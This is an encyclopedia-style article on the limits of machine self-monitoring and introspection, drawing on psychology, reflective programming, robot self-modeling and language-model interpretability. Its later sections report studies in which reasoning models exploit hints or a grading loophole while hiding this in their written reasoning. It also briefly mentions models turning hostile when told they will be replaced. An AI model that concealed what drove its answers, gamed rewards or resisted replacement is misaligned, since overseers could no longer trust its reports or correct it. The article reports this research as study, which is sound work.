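# Limits of machine self-monitoring and metacognition in AI systems

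## What it means for a person or a machine to monitor its own thinking

Metacognition is a system's monitoring and control of its own cognitive processes. A person uses it when they reread a paragraph because they did not take it in. A chess program uses it in a more limited sense when it stops calculating because further calculation is unlikely to change its move. Psychologists have run experiments on metacognition in people since the 1960s, and artificial intelligence researchers have built versions of it into programs for decades. Since about 2023, researchers have looked for it in a growing number of studies of large language models, the text-producing systems behind assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT.

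A machine that reports on or corrects its own reasoning has to work from some description of itself. An engineer may have written that description by hand, the machine may have learned it from the many texts in which people describe their own minds, or training may have produced it without anybody intending it. The content and source of this description matter because people now routinely ask AI systems how sure they are or why they did something, and a fluent reply looks much the same whatever description it is based on.

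### Two levels, with information flowing both ways

The child psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s, modelling it on "metalanguage" (Proust, *Metacognition*, 2025). In his 1979 account, four things interact: a person's goals, the strategies available, metacognitive knowledge (beliefs about one's own abilities, about kinds of task and about which strategies work) and metacognitive experiences, such as the feeling that a page is too hard. Such a feeling prompts the person to draw on metacognitive knowledge to choose a strategy, and the outcome may lead them to revise that knowledge. When Oh and Gobet (2025) rewrote this account as a step-by-step algorithm in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, they found that Flavell assumes people already have metacognitive knowledge and does not specify how they acquire it. Anyone who builds a machine on this plan has to decide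 how the machine will get that knowledge.

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) set out a scheme that much later work uses. It divides cognition into an object level, which does the remembering or calculating, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level. The object level has no model of the meta level. In monitoring, information flows from the object level to the meta level and updates the model. In control, information flows the other way and starts, continues or stops what the object level is doing. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking.

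A system can monitor its thinking without being able to control it, or control it without monitoring it. Control by itself returns no information, so a system without monitoring adjusts its thinking without knowing how that thinking is going. A system with only monitoring can't act on what it detects. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, is built around this distinction. A system may have information that its answer is probably wrong and give the answer anyway, or it may apply the same policy to every answer without telling the good ones from the bad.

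### A student and a search program

When a student memorises vocabulary the night before an exam, the memorising is object-level work. At the meta level, the student sets a target for how well they must know each word tonight in order to know it tomorrow, which Nelson and Narens call the norm of study. After each pass, the student judges how well they have learned the word. They keep studying it, perhaps with a different method, until they judge that they have reached the target, and then move on to the next word.

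The loop works only as well as the judgements that guide it. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, participants who were told to study each item until they were completely sure of recalling it went on to recall 49% of the items. One suspected cause is that people who make the judgement straight after studying still have the word in short-term memory, while the exam will test long-term memory. In Nelson and Narens's own early experiments, people gave very consistent judgements about which items they would later recognise, but those judgements barely predicted what they did recognise. The researchers compared this to a fun-house mirror, which shows the same wrong image every time. Consistency is therefore weak evidence that a self-report is true. Nelson and Narens concluded that psychologists should treat introspection the way an optician treats a telescope, as an instrument whose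 accuracy and distortions both need measuring. They add that people act on their introspective judgements even when those judgements are poor.

Now swap the student for a program that looks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. It finds some tour quickly and keeps improving it for as long as it runs, so something has to settle when to stop. Svegliato, Wray and Zilberstein (2018), in *Meta-Level Control of Anytime Algorithms with Online Performance Prediction*, run two processes side by side. The object-level process searches. About every tenth of a second the meta-level process records the quality of the best tour so far, fits a curve to the record and extends the curve into the future. It scores a tour of quality *q* at time *t* as

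U(q, t) = αq − e^(βt),

where α sets how much a better tour is worth and β how urgently the user wants one. The search continues as long as some future point on the projected curve scores higher than stopping now. A cheaper rule looks only one step ahead, and it has a weakness that any student will recognise: it quits on a plateau. On problems with 50 cities the one-step rule lost 14.3% of the achievable score on average, against 1.1% for the rule that looks further.

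This arrangement closely matches Nelson and Narens's framework. The quality readings are monitoring, the curve is the meta level's model of the object level, and the stop command is control. In *Metareasoning*, Cox and Raja (2008) describe the choice between acting and reasoning further as the most basic decision in this branch of AI.

In older systems, engineers supplied the program's model of itself by solving sample problems in advance, often more than a thousand, and compiling the results into an average profile. Svegliato and colleagues instead let the program build its projection from its current run, which cut the loss on 90-city problems from 3.65% to 1.39%. The numbers in the self-model now come from the program's own behaviour, but the designers still chose what to measure (solution quality and time), which family of curves to fit, and the values of α and β. If the search stalled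 because another process was using too much of the computer's memory, the program would register a flat curve but could not represent the reason.

### How a language model works

The question is harder for language models because nobody writes a curve or a self-description of that kind into their core. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives a textbook treatment, and the explanation below covers only the minimum.

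A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers, using information from the token itself and from the tokens before it. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. After the last layer, the model converts the final activations into output probabilities, one for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, while at a high temperature it picks unlikely tokens more often. The model does not ordinarily receive the temperature as an input.

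What the model computed earlier can therefore influence its later words in two ways. It can do so through the text already produced, which anyone can read, or through the activations at earlier tokens, which the layers can use directly but a reader can't see in the text. Much of the dispute over machine introspection is about whether these activations pass on anything useful.

In pretraining, developers adjust a network's billions of internal weights so that it better predicts the next token across a vast quantity of mostly human writing. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant using example conversations, ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable solutions. The model also learns much of what it will say about itself during post-training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) compared versions of the same pretrained models and found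 that differences in post-training strongly affected performance on introspective tasks. Some older Claude models were reluctant to take part. A model's refusal to talk about its internal states is therefore poor evidence that it has no information about them.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (Cao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) also puts a language model inside Nelson and Narens's loop. The model supplies the monitoring. Before it starts on a problem, it is asked for a score between 0 and 1 on whether it knows how to solve it, and after each attempt it is asked for a second score on whether the answer is right. The researchers supply the control through a small separate program, fitted beforehand to that model's scores on 100 practice problems, which either accepts the answer or triggers another attempt.

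### Terms that are easy to run together

Researchers have no agreed definition of metacognition for language models. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found that researchers use the word for anything from a model revising its own draft to a model evaluating its competence from its internal representations.

A self-report is any statement a system makes about itself, whatever produced it. In Lindsey's example, a model describes itself as a transformer-based language model (the transformer is the usual network design). The description is true, but the model gives it because training taught it to, and it need not have inspected its own architecture.

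A self-model is a system's representation of itself, which it uses to predict, explain or steer its own behaviour. The search program's projected curve is a very small self-model. Cox and Raja imagine a football-playing agent with a more elaborate one. The agent works out that it plans well but is getting weak at passing, so it aims to become a coach.

Introspection is forming a judgement about one's own current internal states through a process that depends on those states. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* gives the example of a person who can usually tell that she is happy without watching her own behaviour. Sources disagree about how private the process must be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) notes that few people would call it introspection if you learned you were angry by seeing your face in a mirror, and it lists as a minimum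 condition that the process yield knowledge only of one's own mind. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan set a looser standard in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025). They had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature setting was high or low. They count a correct answer as introspection because the setting influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the answer.

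Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, reply with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows that person the thermometer on waking. The person correctly announces a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but nobody would call this introspection. The person lacks privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that is not open to an outside observer with the same public evidence. To make the idea testable, Song and colleagues require the system's process to be more reliable than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. This is the more useful standard, because if another model could read the elephant sentence and guess the sampling temperature equally well, asking the first model gains nothing.

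Confabulation is a sincere or fluent explanation of oneself that is not based on the real cause. In the best-known case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers why they had picked a particular pair of stockings. The stockings' position on display had influenced the choice, but the shoppers showed no awareness of this and denied it when the researchers suggested it.

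Meta-representation, the hardest of these terms to define, means an internal state that represents another internal state of the same system. Lindsey gives the example of a model whose activations an experimenter has pushed towards the word "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because that word has become the most likely next token. The report is accurate and the internal state caused it, but the model may have no internal state representing the fact that it was having *a thought about love*. Lindsey therefore sets four criteria for an introspective report: it is accurate, it would change if the state changed, the state's influence on it does not pass through the model's own earlier output, and it comes from a meta-representation. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) adopts the same criteria. The fourth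 is the hardest to establish, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that a process with no representation of its own states can produce exactly the same self-report as a process that has such representations.

Psychologists disagree about whether monitoring requires meta-representation, and Proust describes two camps. One holds that uncertainty is metacognitive only when a creature explicitly judges itself to be uncertain. The other holds that feeling uncertain is enough, and cites 20-month-old children, who turn to a caregiver for help when they cannot remember where a toy is, well before they talk about their mental states. If the second camp is right, a system can monitor itself without having words for its own states.

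### Three claims inside one

Sceptics often say that a machine's self-knowledge is limited by its designers' concepts. This could mean at least three things, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

A system that monitors its own thinking may be able to represent only those aspects of itself that appear in a theory somebody gave it. This is clearly true of the tour-finding program, which represents only its quality and time variables. It is far less obvious whether this is true of a trained network, since nobody gave it a list of variables.

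It may instead mean that the system can *describe* itself only in categories taken from human text. A language model learned the words "confused" and "certain" from people writing about people, and if some state of the network has no counterpart in human experience, the nearest available word may fit it badly. But a borrowed word can still track something real, just as a thermometer tracks temperature on a scale that people invented. People also borrow categories to judge themselves. Proust notes that stereotypes such as "men are better at math" help to shape students' confidence in their own abilities.

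The strongest claim is that the system's internal states have no effect on its reports, so it would say the same things about itself whatever was happening inside. This claim is worth taking seriously because, as Lindsey points out, the training text is full of people introspecting, which gives a model a "playbook" for sounding introspective whether or not it is. The claim is false of the tour-finding program, whose projection changes whenever its search goes differently. A system can therefore be limited to its designers' categories and still receive information about itself. Researchers can test the claim for language models by altering a model's activations directly and seeing whether its reports change, a method called concept injection, or by checking how often its answers are right when it states a given level of confidence.

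There are five positions on these claims. The oldest, from AI research in the 1960s, is that a machine can reason about itself only in the terms of the self-description its designers built in. Another is that language models repeat human descriptions of minds, so their talk of inner states is not evidence that they have them. Some experimenters disagree, arguing that training gives models a little self-knowledge that nobody wrote in, though it may be patchy and unreliable. Others accept most of the sceptic's case but deny that it applies only to machines, because human self-knowledge also relies on borrowed theories and invented reasons. The last position is that the limits come from logic and apply to any sufficiently expressive system that reasons about itself, regardless of its design or training.

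## The view that a machine can reason about itself only in its designers' terms

The oldest of the five positions grew out of a theory by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, about why people become confused when they try to say how their minds relate to their bodies. *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) starts from how people answer questions. Minsky argues that if you can say what would happen in an experiment without running it, something inside you must stand in for the real thing, and your answer describes how the stand-in behaves. He calls the stand-in a model. An object A* is a model of A for an observer to the extent that the observer can use A* to answer questions that interest them about A. How good a model is therefore depends on the questions. A road map, for example, is a good model of a city for a driver but not for somebody who wants to know which streets flood.

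People answer questions about themselves the same way. You can say how tall you are by consulting a model of yourself, but to say what kind of thing you are, you need a further model that describes your self-model. Minsky uses this to explain why so many people believe they have a mind as well as a body. A person's self-model has two loosely joined parts, one for the body as a physical object and one for goals, meanings and social life. When asked about their nature, people report this division, and because the boundary between the parts is blurred, they struggle as soon as they try to say more. Minsky explains free will in much the same way. People find rules for some of their own behaviour, resent the idea that rules control them, and so add a region to the self-model for the will. The region stays empty because whenever they notice a regularity in it, they move that regularity to the part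 with the rules.

Minsky offers no experiments to support these conjectures, but it is harder to reject the principle behind them, that a self-description can be no better than the model it comes from. He expects intelligent machines to be as confused and stubborn about consciousness and free will as people are, and thinks the strength of their convictions will be evidence only about their self-models.

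But this theory leaves open who has to write the self-model, and a child develops one without anyone writing it. To conclude that machines can think about themselves only in their designers' terms, one must also assume that designers supply the self-model. Brian Cantwell Smith, as a doctoral student at MIT, worked out in detail what supplying one involves.

### A program that can read its own state

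Any general-purpose computer can run a model of itself, but the model may not affect the machine running it. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, compares this with a canoeist who falls into a river and works out on the bank that leaning downstream would have helped. The analysis is worthless if the canoeist can't remember what they were doing just before they capsized, or if they paddle off and make the same mistake again. Smith therefore calls a system reflective only if information passes from its activity to its description of itself, and changes in that description affect the activity.

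Smith built such a system by extending Lisp, a programming language long used in AI research. Lisp stores programs in the same kind of structure as data, so a Lisp program can already read and rewrite other Lisp programs. But it can't ordinarily read the state of the processor (usually called the interpreter), the underlying program that carries out its instructions. The processor keeps track of the *environment*, which is the list of names and their current values, and the *continuation*, which is the work left to do with the result of the current step.

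Smith, in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), gives some very small examples of how the extended language, 3-Lisp, exposes this state. One of them adds 11 to the result of a procedure named THREE. When the processor arrives at THREE, the continuation amounts to "take the result, add it to 11 and carry on". In ordinary Lisp the procedure would return a number and never come across this instruction. In 3-Lisp, the programmer can mark THREE as a reflective procedure, and several things then happen:

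1. The processor packages its own state into structures that a program can read. It hands THREE the environment and the continuation, along with any inputs.
2. THREE runs one level up, alongside the processor's own code, where it can inspect these structures like any other data.
3. THREE passes the number 3 to the continuation. The original program picks up where it left off and produces 14.

Another of Smith's procedures, QUIT, receives the same continuation and discards it, so the addition never takes place. A third, BOUND, checks the environment to see whether a name currently has a value. This is computational reflection in the strict sense, because the program reads a description of its own running and changes what runs by changing that description.

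A reflective procedure is also a program, so a processor has to run it, and that processor has its own environment and continuation, which the procedure can't access. To reach them, it would have to call another reflective procedure, which would run one level further up and have the same limitation. Smith therefore defines 3-Lisp as an infinite tower of processors, each running the one below. A real computer can still run 3-Lisp because the processor program can run a copy of itself without storing anything extra. The levels above the highest one in use hold no information that needs to be kept, so an implementation only has to construct a level when a program reaches it. Smith reports that the whole implementing program takes about 50 lines.

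The tower doesn't give the system a complete view of itself at one instant. When a 3-Lisp program reflects, it can inspect what it was doing a moment earlier, but not the processing it is using to reflect. Minsky had reached a similar conclusion. A machine can hold a complete description of its own design without paradox, and with enough memory it can go through a recording of its past operation in every detail. But it can't analyse each step as it takes it, because it would never get past the first step.

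### Why the description sets the limit

A 3-Lisp program has exact access to its own state, which is much more than people have. But it gets that access through two notions, environment and continuation, which come from a theory of Lisp that Smith chose and which the Lisp processor doesn't require. Ordinary Lisp programs never handle an environment as an object, and mathematicians explain the lambda calculus, a close relative of Lisp, without any such notion. If Smith had started from a different theory, 3-Lisp programs would have found different objects when they inspected their own state.

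Smith argues more generally that all knowledge, including self-knowledge, depends on some theory, and that more than one theory always fits the facts about a system. Smith therefore concludes that "in order to reflect you have to use some theory". A program can make explicit whatever its built-in theory describes. Everything else remains in what Smith calls the tacit background, which continues to affect the program but which the program cannot refer to.

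3-Lisp illustrates this. A designer could write its processor to keep track of unfinished work implicitly, with no separate structure for the continuation. Ordinary programs would still give the same answers, but procedures like QUIT would be impossible because there would be no continuation for them to receive and discard. Programs would still have a flow of control but no way to refer to it. In 3-Lisp itself, a program can refer to structures but not to the active process that works on them. Smith's explanation is that nobody had a theory of what a process is.

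Designers may also rely on ideas they have not yet put into words, and a machine can hardly use those ideas to reason about itself. Smith had 3-Lisp working within a few weeks, then spent most of a year putting into words why he had designed it that way. At first, its theory of what symbols stand for, one of the main ideas of the thesis, was not written down anywhere in the running program.

Even the terms a machine has may not mean anything to it. Smith gives the example of a home computer that prints a friend's address on the west coast of Scotland. The computer doesn't know what or where Scotland is, and the person reading the screen connects the word to the place. Smith thinks the same is true of the symbols 3-Lisp uses for its own parts. The causal link between symbol and part is inside the machine, but people supply the interpretation on which the symbol refers to the part, so on this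 account designers provide the meaning of the terms as well as the terms themselves.

Smith applies the principle to people too. We reflect by means of some theory of ourselves, and two people who stop a conversation to sort out a disputed word have to use other words to do it. So dependence on a theory doesn't by itself distinguish machines from people. 3-Lisp differs from us because one person wrote down its theory of itself, and the language has no procedure for developing a better one.

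### Accurate, but only about what is represented

In *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection* (1987), Pattie Maes turned these ideas into a definition that fits any style of programming. She begins with a robot arm and a program that stores the arm's position. The two are causally connected if pushing the arm changes the stored numbers and changing the stored numbers moves the arm. A reflective system is causally connected in this way to its representation of itself, so the representation is always accurate and the system's behaviour always complies with it.

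The people in Nelson and Narens's experiments, who felt sure of words they then failed to recall, had no such guarantee. The usual way to provide it is to make the program's description of itself the same code that runs it, which Maes calls procedural reflection. However, code that runs efficiently is often awkward to reason about. The alternative is to give the system statements about itself, for example that its reasoning must finish within a certain time. These are easier to reason with, but the system then needs a mechanism for making them true, and Maes considered it an open question how far anyone could build one.

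The guarantee covers only the aspects that the system represents. Maes found that existing languages offered a fixed set of reflective facilities. In one of them, an object could have its own instructions for printing itself, but someone had to change the interpreter before objects could have their own instructions for how a user edits them.

In the later article *Computational reflection*, Maes adopts Smith's principle under the name "theory relativity" and illustrates it with three correct descriptions of the same Lisp interpreter. Each description would let a program do different things to itself.

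| Description of the interpreter | What a program can examine or change | What stays implicit |
|---|---|---|
| A single instruction to evaluate the expression | The interpreter as a whole, the program, the environment and the continuation | How the interpreter deals with each kind of expression |
| A list of cases, one for each kind of expression | Internal rules, such as where a function looks up the values of names | The continuation |
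| Operations on registers and memory addresses | Time and memory use | The recursive structure of the interpreter |

In Maes's example, a more detailed self-description isn't always better. The list of cases is far more detailed than the single instruction, yet it loses the continuation, which the single instruction included. The machine-level version is the most detailed of all, but it hides the interpreter's recursive organisation. Designers therefore can't avoid theory relativity by adding detail. They have to decide in advance which questions about itself the system will need to answer, as Minsky's definition of a model implies.

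Maes adds that a reflective system must always have some kernel that it cannot access, because a system that could rewrite everything about itself might not be able to keep running.

### A planner that can notice it is slow

Suppose a warehouse robot's planning program records three things about each job: the goal, the steps in the plan and the time it took to plan. Planning usually takes two seconds, but one job takes nine. The program monitors itself by comparing the figures and detecting that it is slow, and it controls itself by switching to a rougher method that considers fewer alternatives. If it prints "planning is taking longer than usual", the statement is true, and the slowness caused it.

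The robot's camera software has started to label frosted plastic jars as glass, so the planner takes two seconds to plan six steps for putting them on a padded shelf. Every entry in the record looks the same as it would if the label were correct. If a manager asks the program whether it has been making mistakes, it can search its whole history and find nothing. The wrong label is one of the system's own internal states, and the system uses it in planning. But no entry in the self-description represents the relation between a label and the object it is supposed to fit, so the planner cannot form the thought "I am misclassifying jars", even to reject it.

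The limit is a little looser than this suggests. Suppose the software labels full jars as empty, the gripper slips, and the robot has to plan again. The fault appears in the record as lost time, and the program responds by switching to its rougher method, which doesn't help with the jars. A more capable program might find from its records that goals involving jars take longer than others. This would be a useful discovery, even though nobody wrote "trouble with jars" into its vocabulary. Yet the program still couldn't determine whether jars are difficult to handle or its labels for them are wrong. For that, it would need an entry for whether a label is correct and a source of evidence, such as a second camera or a worker's corrections.

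A machine with a hand-written self-description can combine its designers' terms into ideas they did not list, and the combinations may surprise the designers. The view is therefore defensible only as the claim that such a machine can't reason about itself beyond what those terms can express together, given the data that reaches them.

Real programs of the period followed the same pattern. Maes describes a rule from MYCIN, a medical expert system, which concludes that nothing interferes with the patient's bleeding if it is not known whether anything does. The rule is a bit of self-monitoring, since it refers to the program's own ignorance, but it works only because the engineers wrote special code to hold such rules back until all the ordinary ones had failed. It also helps only when the program has reached no conclusion, not when it has confidently reached a wrong one.

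### What designers have put into self-monitoring systems

*How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how far this picture holds for the systems that people went on to build. It reviews 101 relevant reports, found by searching 16 databases, on about 36 metacognitive architectures. These are programs modelled on human thinking that store records of their own processing and use them to improve. The records had to be episodic, like a diary, so that the system could go back to what it had done; a confidence score alone did not qualify.

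About 56% of the architectures keep these records in symbols, such as labelled events. Another 22% attach numbers to the symbols, such as a confidence value. Only one relies entirely on unlabelled numerical data of the kind a neural network produces. Most of the architectures also follow Nelson and Narens in separating an object level from a single meta level. One system in the review has five layers, and none has infinitely many.

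The labels come from the problem the system works on, from the names of its software components, or from everyday psychology. The story-understanding program Meta-AQUA uses labels of the last kind. It records its own processing as events such as "Memory Retrieval" and "Infer", and links them by cause and effect. Its designers also gave it patterns for different kinds of failure, including contradictions, impasses, false expectations and failures of memory. When it fails to understand a story, it searches for a pattern that fits the record. The pattern points to the likely cause and to a suitable way of learning from it. Meta-AQUA is roughly the planner described above with a proper vocabulary for error. It can diagnose memory failures because its designers anticipated them.

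Other systems in the review fit the view less well. CARINA learns how long its own cognitive functions normally take and picks out unusual run times. Catriona Kennedy and Aaron Sloman built a system that learns which events occur in every normal cycle of its own processing. If one of these events fails to occur, the system treats that as a possible sign of a damaged rule and tries to restore the rule from a backup. Both systems learn what is normal without an engineer specifying it, and both can detect an anomaly they have no term for. The second could in principle detect an attack that no one had imagined. However, the designers still chose what each system records and how it responds to an anomaly.

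The review is weaker evidence on whether any of this self-monitoring helps. Researchers had quantitatively compared only about 17% of the architectures with versions of the same system without self-records. Most of these did better with the records. A tutoring program built on CARINA, for example, found usable resources 98% of the time with its memory monitoring on and 71% with it off. Results for the well-known architecture ACT-R were mixed. Learning from its own past episodes generally made it worse at a problem-solving task, and improved it only when the researchers randomised or shrank the problems. Nearly all the tests took place in small artificial worlds. One system looked after plants on a ten-by-ten board, and the only real-world experiment involved a robot playing games about as hard as tic-tac-toe.

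The review also cannot show that self-descriptions *have* to be hand-written, because the 56% figure reflects only what engineers did. Nolte and colleagues looked for systems that their makers present as cognitive architectures, a tradition that favours symbols, and the literature they cover ends in 2023. A different kind of machine is a better place to look for evidence that self-descriptions can be produced another way.

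### Robots that learn what their bodies are like

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, in *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (2006), built a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and gave it no description of how its parts fitted together. The robot made a random movement and recorded what its sensors registered, including how far its body tilted. Its software then generated candidate bodies and tested them in a physics simulation, keeping those that would have produced similar readings. Quite different bodies can produce the same few readings, so the software next looked for a movement for which the remaining candidates predicted different results, and the robot made that movement. After 16 movements, the software used the best candidate to work out a way of walking in simulation, and the robot then walked.

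When the researchers removed part of one leg, the sensor readings no longer matched the self-model. A fixed model would have continued to represent four whole legs, but the software revised this one and the robot found a different gait. No engineer had described a robot with three and a half legs or written a rule for how one should walk.

Still, the researchers fixed much of this by hand. They gave the robot a list of its parts, and it had to discover how they were arranged. They also supplied the physics simulation, the sensors, the method for choosing informative movements and the goal of moving forward. Every self-model the robot could consider was an arrangement of the listed parts. The robot learned which description of itself was true, but its designers had chosen the terms of that description, a situation Smith and Maes would have recognised.

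Later robots relied much less on their designers' terms. In *Task-Agnostic Self-Modeling Machines* (2019), Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson had a robot arm with four joints make about a thousand random movements and trained a neural network on the results, without a parts list or a simulation of the arm. After about 35 hours of training, the network's predictions matched the real arm to within roughly four centimetres. The arm then picked up objects and put them in a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position along the way, and 44% of the time using the self-model alone. When the researchers swapped in a deformed part, the mismatch between prediction and result revealed the change, and the network learned the new shape from further movements.

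Boyuan Chen and colleagues went further in *Fully Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2022). Their robot arm moved for about three hours in front of five cameras while a network learned which points in space the arm occupies for any setting of its joints. The learned model was accurate to about 1% of the arm's workspace. By 2025, Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Lipson had taught a robot to model its own shape and movement using brief footage from a single ordinary camera, as they describe in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*.

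### What is left of the view

A defender of the view can reply that all these robots model their bodies. An arm is part of the physical world, and learning its shape is closer to learning the shape of a table than to examining one's own reasoning. Nolte and colleagues likewise exclude models of a system's own body from metacognition. This is a good objection. The 2006 robot could detect that a leg had become shorter, but it could not have detected that its software was bad at generating candidate bodies or had chosen uninformative movements, because no part of the self-model represented the modelling process.

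But the objection concedes that a network can learn a model of an arm from data. The original claim was that a machine can represent itself only in terms its designers supplied, and it makes no obvious difference to that claim whether "itself" means the arm or the planner. We therefore need a reason why another network couldn't learn a model of a planner from records of its planning. Kennedy and Sloman's system already did a little of this when it learned its own normal pattern of events. The practical difficulty is that a camera can independently check where an arm is, while it's often unclear what could independently check a step of reasoning.

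A defender can also point out that the designers still made some of the choices. Chen's network predicts only whether the robot occupies a given point, because the researchers trained it to do that. It gives no estimate of the arm's weight. But nobody chose the numbers inside the network or decided which features of the arm they should track. If "the designers' terms" means a vocabulary that someone wrote down, the claim is true of 3-Lisp and the warehouse planner but false of the later robots. If it means the sensors, the training data and the goal of training, the claim is true of the robots too, but it is much weaker, because designers can choose what a network must predict without knowing what it will come to represent in order to predict it.

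The robots can't tell anyone about it. Chen's network has no words for whatever distinctions it draws between states of the arm, so a person would have to study the network and name them. Language models learned such words from text in which people describe themselves, and the words may or may not correspond to anything inside the model.

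## The view that language models repeat human descriptions of minds

Engineers don't give language models the sort of self-description that Smith wrote for 3-Lisp. Sceptics argue that the models talk about themselves by imitating the people in their training text, who describe how they worked out a sum, why they left a job or what it's like to have a name on the tip of the tongue. The models would then not need to draw on their own thinking. On this view, their self-descriptions are limited by what people have written about themselves and by what companies train models to say, whereas Smith and Maes found the limit in the designer's theory.

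Pretraining makes this view plausible. Suppose the training text contains a sum that a pupil solved, followed by the pupil's explanation. Pretraining rewards the network for predicting the pupil's words, regardless of how the network would do the sum. So the network can learn one way of adding and a quite different way of explaining addition, and no step of pretraining compares the two.

A language model can discuss its moods, motives and memory at any length, but no mechanism guarantees that any of it is true. A 3-Lisp program, by contrast, could refer to very few things about itself but was always right about them.

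Post-training adds a second influence. In February 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, proposed that AI assistants are characters. *Why Do LLMs Think They Are Human?* summarises the proposal as saying that a network learns in pretraining to simulate a vast range of people, from forum posters to fictional heroes, and post-training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. If that is right, the assistant answers questions about itself as such a character would. The character may also inherit human ideas that fit it poorly. *The Artificial Self* describes simulated tests in which researchers provoke hostility by telling a model that a newer one is about to replace its weights, as if this were death. A model that identified with its whole family of models could just as easily treat the replacement as growing older.

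### Adding 36 and 59

The clearest evidence for the view comes from an example of a language model adding two-digit numbers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, arrives at its outputs. They approximated the model with a substitute network built from "features", components that each become active for something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 9, and traced how these features influence each other. Because the substitute is imperfect, they tested its predictions by suppressing or swapping features in the real model and checking whether the output changed as expected.

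Given 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for "near 36" and "near 60" activate a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate what amounts to a memorised entry in the addition table, which indicates that the sum ends in 5.

The model then combines the two results. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model outputs 95 even though its estimate was off by three.

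The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. This is the method taught at school, but neither path uses it. To check that the conversation hadn't prompted a different method, the researchers traced the answer again with the conversational wording and found the same features active.

The model's explanation is partly right, since the second path does rely on 6 and 9 making a number that ends in 5. But the defining steps of the school method are carrying the 1 and adding the tens separately, and the traced computation does neither. Lindsey and colleagues' account of the mismatch resembles the pupil example: the model learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a separate process.

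The memorised entry for 6 and 9 is also active in tasks where few people would say they were adding, such as completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The publication year is the volume number plus the year before the journal's founding, which ends in 9, so it ends in 5, and the model predicts 1995. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. People normally copy or look up the year in a citation, so the training text is unlikely to describe what the model does here.

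One sum in one small model is a narrow basis for a general claim. The tracing method gave its inventors satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing, so they could have missed a step where the model carries a digit. But Claude isn't the only model that does arithmetic differently from the way schools teach it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating the helices.

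### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Claude 3.5 Haiku explained its sum only after giving the answer. Many newer models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then answer. One might expect this text to be more reliable, because the model uses it to reach the answer.

In 2025 Anthropic tested this with two such models, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. The researchers asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A or grading code that gave the answer away. Some hints were right and some deliberately wrong. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint.

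On average, Claude mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases, and R1 did so in 39%. More training did little to fix this. According to The Decoder, the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. The researchers also trained models in settings where a loophole gave wrong answers a high score. The models learned to exploit the loophole and disclosed this in fewer than 2% of cases.

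These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is graded. *Lie to Me* (2026) ran a similar test on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A Claude Sonnet model classified 69.7% of the reasoning as acknowledging the hint, while an automatic pipeline that combined text patterns with other language models classified 82.6% that way. The gap was largest, at 43 percentage points, for hints in which the user suggested an answer. Both methods ranked the models in the same order, so comparisons between models are more reliable than any single rate.

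The problem persists in newer models. Claude models as recent as Fable 5 follow planted hints, though less often than the 2025 models did, and less often when the hint is wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models follow wrong hints comparatively often and rarely mention them. But the companies now release only a summary of their models' reasoning, and a summary could omit a hint that the full text mentioned.

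A hint such as "the answer is A" is so simple that a model can use it without writing anything down. On a long problem, the model may need its written steps to reach the answer, and would then be less able to omit the ones that mattered. The hint studies show that written reasoning can omit a decisive influence, but they don't measure how often this happens on difficult problems.

### Two ways of talking about oneself

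When people ask an assistant about its inner life, it usually replies that it is only a language model and has no feelings. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, found that this disclaimer depends partly on formatting that users never see, so it may not be the model's settled view of itself.

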